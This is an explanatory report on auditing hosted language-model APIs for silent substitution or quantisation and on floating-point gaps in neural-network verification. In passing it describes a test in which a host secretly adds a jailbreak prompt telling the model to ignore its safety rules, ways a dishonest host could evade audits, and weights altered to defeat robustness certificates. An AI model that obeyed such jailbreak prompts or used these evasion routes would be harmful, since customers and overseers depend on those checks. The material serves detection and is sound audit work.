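A statistical test has to allow for variation between correct runs of the same model, which can be large. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same input 1,000 times on the same inference engine. The lab got 80 different outputs, even though the temperature was zero.

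### Why identical requests get different answers

The number of requests a server processes in one batch depends on how busy it is, and a different batch size changes the rounding in the model's calculations. When two tokens have almost the same score, this can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text. This is why the runs in Khatri's batch-size tests disagreed far more often at the twentieth token than at the first.

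Other people's requests can more directly affect the output of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. If a subnetwork accepts a limited number of tokens at a time, a token's route can depend on the other tokens in the batch.

Comparing a hosted model's answers word for word with those of a reference copy does not work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions at temperature zero to several hosts of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and to copies they ran themselves. The hosts' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies. Even if two runs have a 99.9% chance of agreeing on each token, a 1,000-token answer has only a 37% chance of matching throughout.

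Thinking Machines Lab showed that batch-invariant kernels remove much of the variation. These routines add up the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. If the model, the software and the type of chip also stay the same, the results are identical. A tester could then rerun a request and reject any answer that differed by even a single bit.

But the host and the tester would need the same kernels and hardware, and hosts often write their own kernels and use several types of GPU. The tester would also have to generate the answer again token by token. Feeding the finished answer back in as a prompt is quicker, but it may use a different routine, as *Vosti* found in SGLang. Even an exact match wouldn't reveal a bug that the host's and tester's software share.

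### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Developers have a similar problem inside their own training runs. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often generate the answers with a fast engine such as vLLM and calculate the weight updates in a separate training framework. Both programs load the same weights, but they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The basic training method assumes that the model being updated wrote the text, but strictly speaking a slightly different model did.

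One correction is to weight each token by its probability in the trainer divided by its probability in the sampler. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.48, the weight is 0.96. The weight for a whole answer is the product of these ratios. If each ratio is typically off by 1%, in a random direction, the product over 500 tokens is typically off by about 25%.

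Karvonen and colleagues didn't study training, but they did measure how far two programs can diverge with the same weights. They generated text in Hugging Face's Transformers library and replayed it in vLLM. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the two programs agreed about as well as two vLLM servers on different GPUs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the average disagreement was 0.06 on a scale explained below, compared with 0.05 for a version compressed to 4 bits. (The 4-bit version did more often pick tokens that the reference would have excluded altogether, 1.1% of the time against 0.2%.)

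If a developer sampled from such a model in one program and trained it in the other, the training text would come from a noticeably different model. The mismatch between the two implementations, normally part of the deployment gap, would then affect the weights and become part of the training gap.

### Checks that can't detect quantisation

A suspicious customer might start by asking the model what it is. Cai and colleagues asked each model 500 times and found that the answers could identify its family and developer but not its size or number format. A host can change the answer with an instruction such as "You are LLaMA", although some models occasionally contradicted the instruction.

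The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of its 8-bit version, using 10,000 training examples from each. The classifiers were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Benchmarks weren't much help either, because the two versions' scores were so close. Llama-3-8B scored 62.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 62.3%.

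A customer who knows only that quantisation has a small effect on average needs a test that can detect many small changes at once.

### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The tester sends a set of prompts several times to both the host and a reference copy of the model, using the same settings. If the host is running the same model, its answers should resemble the reference's answers as closely as the reference's answers resemble one another.

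To measure this, Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a given prompt, it is

MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

where *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the reference, *z* and *z*′ are two answers from the host, and E means the average over all such pairs. The function *k* measures similarity. The version that worked best counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The tester averages the result over all the prompts.

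Suppose the reference returns "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the host returns "the dog sat" and "a dog sat". The reference's two answers match each other at two positions, and so do the host's. The four pairs of one reference answer and one host answer match at 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2.

To decide whether 2 is suspiciously large, the tester can use a permutation test, which shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates the MMD. If both groups came from the same model, the original MMD should be similar to the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of groupings with an MMD at least as large as the original one. Four answers can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, and the other two ways both give −1, so the p-value here is 1/3. Four answers can't give a lower p-value even when the groups separate perfectly,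 so Gao and colleagues typically used 250 from each source, or about 10 for each of 25 prompts.

The researchers tested the method on models they had altered themselves. The table shows the method's power, the share of trials in which it detected the change. The last column shows how often it wrongly flagged an unchanged model.

| Model | 4-bit version | 8-bit version | Unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
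| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test's median power across a range of changes and models was 77.4%, but the results varied widely. The test did no better than chance on the 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B.

### The 2024 audit and its critics

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 versions of four Llama models hosted by nine companies. A hosted version failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit copies of the published weights. Eleven of the 31 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

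All of Perplexity's services failed the test. In one example, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B completed a book citation three times with the same publisher and year, while the reference model's completions varied. A lower temperature than the testers requested could explain this, but the paper doesn't establish the cause. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's version was about as far from the reference model as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

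Together AI passed every test, although it disclosed at the time that it used quantisation. A pass therefore doesn't show that a host has left the model unchanged. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that the researchers didn't share the results with any of the companies before publication.)

The audit describes services as they were two years ago, and later studies have found the method less effective. Cai and colleagues found that the test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5% of the time, which is its false alarm rate. This agrees with several of the rows above. When they mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from its 8-bit version, the test did no better than chance if only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. A dishonest host could exploit this, and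 a fault that affects only some requests, like the routing fault in Claude, could go undetected for the same reason.

Cai and colleagues also argue that differences in inference software cause false alarms. Their example is weak because they cite the distances that Gao and colleagues measured for Together AI, whose services passed the test.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the MMD test flagged Hugging Face's hosted Mistral-7B in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, so the answers no longer lined up with the reference model's. Once the researchers put the space back, the test flagged the service in only 21% of trials, which they don't count as a significant difference.

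### Ranking each answer

Zhu and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on lining up characters. It uses the reference model to judge how typical each of the host's answers is:

1. Send a prompt to the host once, and run it 100 times on the reference model.
2. For each token of each answer, find its place in the reference's list of likely next tokens. The top token is first, the next is second, and so on. Average the logarithms of these places to get a score for the answer.
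3. Calculate the share of the reference's 100 answers that score lower than the host's. If 83 of them do, the host's rank is 0.83. Break any ties at random.
4. Repeat this for 100 prompts.

If the host is running the reference model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference's answers, so the 100 ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the host's model tends to choose less likely tokens, the ranks will bunch towards 1. Zhu and colleagues measure the unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

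ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

where *n* is the number of prompts and *r*ᵢ is the *i*th smallest rank. With four prompts, ranks of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are perfectly even and give 0.02. Ranks of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.78.

The test needs only one answer per prompt, and the prompts can be ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from real conversations with ChatGPT. This makes it harder for a host to recognise an audit and send those requests to a better model. A host might be able to do so if the same prompt arrived ten times.

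To compare the methods, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to an altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged each test's statistical power over that range. The rank test averaged 39% and the MMD test 21% against a 4-bit Gemma-2 9B, but they averaged 64% and 63% against a 4-bit Llama-3.2 3B. Both averaged over 75% when the host secretly added a jailbreaking prompt, which tells the model to ignore its safety rules. Neither reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

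When the reference model's GPU was changed from an A6000 to an A100, the rank test flagged the change in at most 9% of trials. It flagged Llama-3.2 3B on two commercial hosts, Nebius and Novita, in over 95% of trials, and the MMD test gave nearly the same results. The study doesn't report what those hosts had changed.

### Replaying the host's random choices

Most of the noise in these tests comes from random sampling. Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, removes this noise by having the host and the tester use the same random numbers.

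Computers produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. vLLM uses these numbers for Gumbel-max sampling. For each possible next token, it draws a random number *g*, multiplies it by the temperature *T*, and adds the result to the token's logit ℓ. It then picks the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but once the seed is fixed, the choice depends only on the logits.

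The tester can therefore check each token in turn:

1. Send the host a prompt with a chosen seed and fixed sampling settings, and save the answer.
2. Feed the prompt and the answer together through a trusted copy of the model. This gives the logits at every position in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the text.
3. Recreate the random numbers from the seed, and find the token that the trusted copy would have picked at each position.
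4. Subtract the total for the host's token from the total for the expected token.

The score for one token is

δ = (ℓ(expected) + *T* × *g*(expected)) − (ℓ(host's) + *T* × *g*(host's))

If the host picked the expected token, the score is zero. Otherwise, it shows how far the host's token was from winning.

The following numbers are invented. The model is choosing between three tokens at temperature 1, and the host is secretly using a quantised version.

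| Token | Random number | Trusted logit | Trusted total | Quantised logit | Quantised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| dog | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| fox | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The trusted copy would have picked "dog", but the host returns "cat". The tester can't see the host's logits, but can subtract the trusted copy's value for "cat" from its value for "dog" to get a score of 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3. If the host had returned "fox", the score would have been 1.0. Ordinary rounding would rarely change which word is picked when the gap is 0.3, though it might when the gap is 0.01.

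One odd token could occur by chance, so the tester averages the scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens and compares that average with averages from servers known to be correct. The tester also caps each score, because a token that top-p or top-k sampling should have excluded would otherwise have an infinite score.

### How many tokens the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues report the results as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a faulty server scores higher than one from a correct server. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that the test always separates the two.

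These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three models. The correct servers used two types of GPU, so the test had to tolerate the differences between them.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KV cache compressed to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
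| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The test can detect 4-bit quantisation from a few paragraphs of text. An AUC of 0.999 slightly overstates its performance, because it includes thresholds at which the test would wrongly flag many honest hosts. If the tester limits false alarms to 1% of correct batches, the corresponding figure is 0.977 at 300 tokens, and it takes 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000.

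The test needs so many tokens because a faulty server usually produces the same token as a correct one. Karvonen and colleagues often saw over 95% of tokens match even when a server had a minor fault, and each matching token scores zero.

The temperature error was much harder to detect. With the limit on false alarms, the test did no better than chance even at 10,000 tokens. A temperature of 1.1 changes few choices, and the differences between the two GPU types hid its effect. When the tester used the same GPU and software as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the error.

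The researchers also simulated a sampling bug that ignored the logits 1% of the time and chose at random between the two most likely tokens. Averaging all the scores missed this bug on the same model, because the many small scores diluted the few large ones. Counting only the most extreme scores raised the AUC to 1.0 at 10,000 tokens. A tester who doesn't know what kind of fault to expect should therefore summarize the scores in several ways, which takes almost no extra computation once the scores are available.

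A simpler method, which needs no seed, is to measure the cross-entropy, or how unlikely the host's tokens are on average according to the trusted copy. It detected the temperature error that Token-DiFR did not, but it can need five to ten times as many samples to detect quantisation. It is also easy to fool, because quantisation raises the cross-entropy slightly and a lower temperature reduces it. When the researchers made the two effects cancel out, the cross-entropy test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

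Karvonen and colleagues say that Token-DiFR detects 8-bit quantisation that the rank test misses. The two papers tested different models and 8-bit formats, so we can't tell from them how large the advantage is. The rank test also examined about 3,000 of the host's tokens (100 answers of up to 30 tokens), so the difference isn't due to the number of tokens and probably comes from knowing the random numbers.

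### Trying it on real hosts

The test works at non-zero temperatures only if the host accepts a seed and the tester knows how the host turns it into random numbers. A correct host that ignored the seed would fail the test badly, as the first row of the table shows. At temperature zero the seed doesn't matter, because the random numbers are multiplied by zero and the expected token is the one with the highest logit.

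In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this method to test five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. They sent 2,000 prompts to each, collected about 500,000 tokens per host, and compared the scores with those of their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Groq scored between the 16-bit version and one with an 8-bit KV cache. SiliconFlow scored close to the 8-bit version, which it advertised.

Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A changed template changes the model's input, so the test was right to report a mismatch, but the mismatch doesn't show that the hosts had damaged the model or that their answers were worse.

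The tester also has to decide what counts as a correct server. Karvonen and colleagues left the Transformers version of Qwen3-30B-A3B out of their main comparison because it differed so much from vLLM. Including it would have meant tolerating differences as large as those from an 8-bit KV cache. The tester can't make this choice from statistics alone, because it depends on how much difference the customer will accept.

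A dishonest host could serve the correct model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at all other temperatures. Checking ordinary traffic therefore requires a shared seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that hosts adopt a common sampling procedure, such as vLLM's, so that testers don't need a new check for each company. They didn't test speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. Many hosts use it to save time, and a tester would need to know how the host had chosen each token.

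### Activation fingerprints

Tokens carry little information about the calculation that produced them. If quantisation changes every activation but the model still selects the same token, Token-DiFR gives a score of zero. Activation-DiFR, the second method in the same paper, compares the activations directly.

A model may have over 4,000 activations per token in a single layer, which is too much to send with every answer. The host therefore compresses them into a short fingerprint. It multiplies the list of activations *a* by a random matrix *P*, which reduces them to, say, eight numbers. The tester runs the same text through a trusted copy, applies the same matrix to its activations *â*, and calculates the distance

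*d* = ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖

Random projections like this approximately preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so if the original activations are far apart, the fingerprints probably are too.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC of 0.991 from one token and 0.9997 from two. It detected an 8-bit KV cache with an AUC of 0.998 from eight tokens, whereas Token-DiFR needed about 3,000. The fingerprints took 25% to 75% less data than those of an earlier method, TOPLOC, and don't require a shared seed.

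However, the host has to cooperate by adding code to its engine that records the activations and sends the fingerprints. It must also run the correct model to produce them, so a host that switched to a quantised model to save money would lose the savings.

The method can't check how the host picked its tokens. A host could write any text, run it through the correct model and send valid fingerprints. The method would also miss an accidental sampling fault like the one in Claude. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

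### Asking for a random number

All the methods so far require the tester to run the model, which is expensive for the largest ones. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) tries to identify a model from one-word answers. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ. When asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5's most common answer was 47 and Llama 3.3's was 53.

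Bruckner asked 165 models on OpenRouter ten such questions in four languages, including requests for a random colour, a random city and a coin flip. Most models answered each question 30 times in each language, and collecting all the answers cost $34.44. To compare two models, Bruckner measured how much their answer distributions differed for each question and language, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common), and averaged the results.

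The typical distance was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers and 0.46 between two different models' answers. A tester can set a threshold between these values and accept any host whose distance falls below it. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of other models. With only eight of the 40 combinations of question and language, or about 120 requests, the error rate was 10.6%.

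This is a cheap way to spot a completely different model. It hasn't been shown to detect quantisation, because Bruckner measured its error rates by comparing each model with other models, not with compressed versions of itself. Its 7.3% false-match rate is also too high to prove much about a single host. Across Bruckner's 27,060 comparisons between different models, that rate means almost 2,000 false matches. Bruckner also found a close match between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open-weight Qwen model. The distance between them was 0.141, about the same as between two halves of one model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

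The same model also gave different answers on different hosts. The typical distance between two hosts of one model was 0.23, and 10 of the 34 host pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Most different models are much further apart than that, so Bruckner overstates the result in writing that these 10 host pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. They could still be worth testing with Token-DiFR when the model's weights are public.

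### When the weights are closed

A customer who uses a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, can't run a trusted copy, so they can't use the rank test or either DiFR method, although the provider could use all three internally. The customer can instead save the service's answers to a fixed set of prompts and run the same prompts again later. Gao and colleagues designed their test with this use in mind, and the earlier answers serve as the reference.

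The test is sensitive to small amounts of further training. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, the test detected the change more than half the time after 42 training steps, even though its prompts were Wikipedia text unrelated to code. A customer might therefore notice an unannounced update without first guessing which subject it affected.

A customer who tests a hosted model every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should expect two or three false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to about 5%, the customer would have to lower the chance per test to 0.1%, which makes real changes harder to detect.

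A detected change may also be an improvement. If the service was already faulty when the customer saved the first answers, a later repair would look like a fault.

Some closed models are available from more than one company, so customers can compare the services. Bruckner found a distance of 0.39 between GPT-4 on OpenAI's service and on Microsoft Azure, which is large for two copies of one model. The comparison doesn't show which service had changed, or whether both were running the same version.

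Stronger evidence has to come from the provider. A provider could in principle publish a cryptographic proof that it ran a particular model, but one system cited by Karvonen and colleagues takes about 44 minutes to generate the proof for a single token from a 7-billion-parameter model.

A faster option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that can certify which program and weights it loaded. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B in one on an NVIDIA H100. This reduced tokens per second by 15% with one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 at a time. The certificate would rule out a secret substitution, but not a bug in the certified program.

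*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for hosted models and found that every cryptographic or hardware method of protecting customers from the provider needs the provider's cooperation, so customers can't introduce these methods themselves.

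## Mathematical proofs about a network and the network that runs

Statistical tests and vendor checks cover only the inputs that someone sends. A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has a stated property for every input in a given set. But most verifiers prove this for an idealised network that never rounds its numbers, while the network running on a phone or server rounds at almost every step.

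### What a verifier needs and what it returns

A verifier needs a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. The network usually comes as an ONNX file. One common test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation. An engineer can give a range for each number and ask whether the network ever recommends a particular turn within those ranges. For image classifiers, the usual property is robustness, which means that every image within a small distance of a given image gets the same label.

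The verifier returns one of three answers. "True" means it has proved the property for every input in the set. "False" means some input breaks the property, and the verifier normally supplies that input as a counterexample. "Unknown" means it found neither a proof nor a counterexample, often because it ran out of time.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier answers "true", and complete if the verifier answers "true" whenever the property holds. Neither quality is much use alone, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound and one that always answered "true" would be complete. Unsoundness is the more dangerous defect because an unsound verifier can approve a network that lacks the property.

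### Interval bounds on a two-input network

The simplest way to get a sound answer is interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could produce. Suppose a network has two inputs and gives a score to each of two classes:

A = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

B = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input (1.0, 0.5), A is 1.5 and B is 0.5, so the network picks A. To check whether it still picks A when each input moves by up to 0.1, the verifier does the following:

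1. It sets the input ranges, which are 0.9 to 1.1 for *x*₁ and 0.4 to 0.6 for *x*₂.
2. It adds the two lowest values and the two highest values, so A is between 1.3 and 1.7.
3. It subtracts the highest *x*₂ from the lowest *x*₁, and the lowest *x*₂ from the highest *x*₁, so B is between 0.3 and 0.7.
4. It subtracts the highest B from the lowest A. The margin A − B is at least 0.6, so the answer is true.

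The smallest margin the network can produce is 0.8. The bound is lower because it combines A's minimum, which occurs when *x*₁ is 0.9, with B's maximum, which occurs when *x*₁ is 1.1, and *x*₁ can't have both values at once.

If the inputs can move by 0.3, the same steps show only that the margin is at least −0.2. The real minimum is 0.4, but this bound is too loose to prove the property, so the answer is unknown. The verifier can then split the range of *x*₁ at 1.0 and check each half separately. These checks show that the margin is at least 0.1 in both halves, which proves the property. This technique, called branch and bound, can settle hard cases, but the number of pieces may grow very quickly.

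If the inputs can move by 0.6, the property is false, because the input (1.0, −0.1) gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 1.1.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* compares 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with tighter bounds than those described above. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

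The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, had 138 million parameters. That number overstates how well verification scales, because the competition included only 18 problems for VGG-16, and some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers, which are closer in design to a language model, had about 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B has over 100,000 times as many as either.

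Small networks can also be hard to verify. One team trained six image classifiers with a method that makes robustness easier to prove, then ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems about them. It failed to solve 2,994 of the problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

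### Running a counterexample through both versions

A counterexample is an ordinary input, so an engineer can run it through both the reference model and the artifact. Suppose the verifier analysed an exported ONNX file. There are four possible results:

| Reference model | Artifact | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the property | Breaks the property | Training left a real weakness, and deployment preserved it |
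| Breaks the property | Keeps the property | The versions differ on this input, though the artifact may fail on a nearby one |
| Keeps the property | Breaks the property | Export or a later step introduced the failure |
| Keeps the property | Keeps the property | The verifier made an error, or the exported file differs from both versions |

The margin between the top two scores helps narrow down the cause. If they are 0.000001 apart, rounding is enough to explain a disagreement. If they are far apart, the engineer should look for a wrong operator or a damaged weight, for example by comparing activations layer by layer.

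If the two networks agree on a counterexample, this shows only that they agree on that input. Counterexamples close to a decision boundary should still make good test inputs, because most of the answers that changed in Rane's working 8-bit builds were for inputs near a boundary. If the verifier returns "true", the engineer has no counterexample to replay.

Competition organisers Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, breaking the property being verified on one machine but not on another. They hadn't noticed this problem in earlier years.

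They scored the 2025 results twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001. Each newly accepted counterexample made any "true" answer to that problem wrong. Four tools gained 51 errors between them. A fifth, SobolBox, gained 382, but its "true" answers come from sampling and aren't proofs.

The 51 answers may have been correct, because the tolerance changes the property being checked. One tool can correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the looser version. In 2026 the organisers still gave points for near misses on the output side, but no longer counted them against a tool that had answered "true". They also replayed every counterexample in one fixed version of ONNX Runtime. This makes the scores repeatable, but the organisers acknowledge that another runtime could classify borderline cases differently.

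### Two different functions

Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers prove properties of the theoretical network instead of the deployed one. They write the theoretical network as *f*(*x*; *θ*), which applies the weights *θ* to the input *x* in exact arithmetic. The deployed network is *r*(*x*; *θ*, *E*), where *E* is the environment, including the number format, the chip, the software and the order of additions. If that order varies between runs, *r* gives a set of possible outputs for one input.

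If *f* stands for the margin between the right class and another class, a verifier tries to prove that

*f*(*x*; *θ*) ≥ 0 for every *x* in the set

Users of the deployed network need a different guarantee:

*z* ≥ 0 for every *x* in the set that the computer can represent, and every *z* in *r*(*x*; *θ*, *E*)

A property can hold for the mathematical network but not for the network that runs, or the reverse. Rounding can push a tiny positive margin below zero. It can also hide a failure, since single precision stores a margin of −10⁻⁵⁰ as zero.

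Careful verifiers allow for rounding, but only in their own calculations. They round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval between them always contains the exact value of *f*. Szász and colleagues show that this isn't enough even for a network that only adds up fixed numbers.

For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to compute 3 + 3 + 4 + 1000 − 1000, which is 10. A verifier that works from left to right gets 6, 10, 1010 and 10. These all fit in three digits, so its interval contains only 10. If the inference engine starts with 1000 instead, adding 3 gives 1003, which rounds back to 1000. Adding the other 3 and the 4 also leaves 1000. Subtracting 1000 then gives 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

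If the verifier follows the engine's order instead, the first addition gives an interval from 1000 to 1010. The next two additions raise the upper end to 1020 and then 1030. After the subtraction, the interval runs from 0 to 30, which contains both the exact answer and the engine's.

Szász and colleagues prove when interval bounds are reliable for a sum:

- The interval contains the exact sum, whatever order the verifier uses.
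- It also contains the engine's result if the engine always uses one order and the verifier follows that order with the same number format and rounding rule.
- If the engine's order can vary, the lower bound is safe if the verifier uses the order that gives the smallest result, and the upper bound is safe if it uses the order that gives the largest.

It's hard to find the smallest and largest results that different ways of adding the same numbers can produce. Adding them from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, doesn't always work. There are about 34 million ways to add ten numbers, and a network layer may add thousands. Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method exists, because a very similar problem is known to be NP-hard. Verifiers with tighter bounds than the interval method have the same weakness, because they do essentially the same calculation for a plain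 sum.

Szász and colleagues confirmed the gap with purpose-built networks that misled every verifier they tested.

### How often rounding invalidates a proof

Ordinary networks seem much less vulnerable. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that relies on a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. The certifier approves an input *x* if

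*m*(*x*) > *L* × *ε*

where *m*(*x*) is the margin, *L* is the constant and *ε* is the distance that the input may move. If the margin is 0.50, *L* is 1.5 and *ε* is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 0.45, so the certifier approves the input.

Murray found approved inputs on three normally trained image classifiers for which the network's single-precision answer changed within the approved distance. But those distances were about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. At the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray's search found no failures among the approved test images.

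The results were worse when an attacker controlled the weights. On an altered model for recognising handwritten digits, the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and Murray's search found failures for 24 of them. On an altered model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the search found failures for 370 images, or 7.9% of those approved. Both models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so an accuracy test might not have raised suspicion.

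For an honest developer who deploys in single precision, rounding is probably a minor threat to a proof. Quantisation is a bigger threat, because a proof about a single-precision network doesn't cover an 8-bit build such as Rane's. Some verifiers can bound the difference between a network and its quantised version over a whole set of inputs, but Murray notes that these verifiers assume both versions run in exact arithmetic.

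### Making the proof fit the deployed network

Szász and colleagues point to one solution, fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error. It stores each number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, so addition is exact in any order unless a result is too large to store. Multiplication still needs rounding, and the engine has to round the way the verifier assumes. Different integer kernels can round differently, as Shin's did.

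Another solution is to record the order of operations and have the verifier follow it. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking neural-network calculations, mentions FPRev, a tool that works out the order used by a particular combination of software and hardware. *TAO* also describes training systems that log their rounding decisions so that a different GPU can repeat them exactly, but this makes training considerably slower and requires considerable engineering work. A proof that assumes one order might have to be redone if the chip, library or batch size changes.

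Engineers can also search for failures directly, by repeatedly adjusting an input to reduce the margin. A search that returns "true" whenever it finds nothing is complete, because it never rejects a network that has no failures, but it isn't sound, because it may overlook a failure. Szász and colleagues add that the search must run on the deployed implementation, since a search on the reference model could miss failures that appear only after deployment.

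A more ambitious approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including the effects of rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of softsign, a function that should never decrease as its input grows but sometimes does in single precision. Earlier attempts to use program verifiers on neural-network code had mixed results. According to Murray, the networks in one benchmark for this approach have only up to 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solve few of its problems.

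### A bound that covers every order

Murray's own solution avoids the search for the worst order by using a limit that holds for all of them. When a layer adds up *n* products of weights *w*ᵢ and inputs *x*ᵢ, the rounding error is at most

((1 + *u*)ⁿ − 1) × Σ|*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ|

plus a tiny allowance for numbers very close to zero. Here *u* is the largest relative error in one operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision.

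In the three-digit example, *u* is 0.005, there are four additions, and the absolute values add up to 2,010, so the result is within about 41 of the exact answer, whatever the order of the additions. This gives a range of −31 to 51. It is wider than the interval of 0 to 30 for the engine's actual order, but the verifier can compute it without being given that order.

Murray extends this limit through all the layers, checks that no value becomes too large to store, and changes the certifier's test to

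*m*(*x*) − *L* × *ε* − (*E*₁ + *E*₂) > 0

where *m*(*x*) is now the deployed network's margin. *E*₁ limits the rounding error in that margin, and *E*₂ limits the error at any other input within the distance *ε*. In the earlier example, the margin had 0.05 to spare. The certifier would still approve the input if each error were at most 0.01, but not if each could be 0.03.

The table shows the share of test images that the network classified correctly and the certifier approved, in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measured differences to tighten the limits.

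| Test images | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

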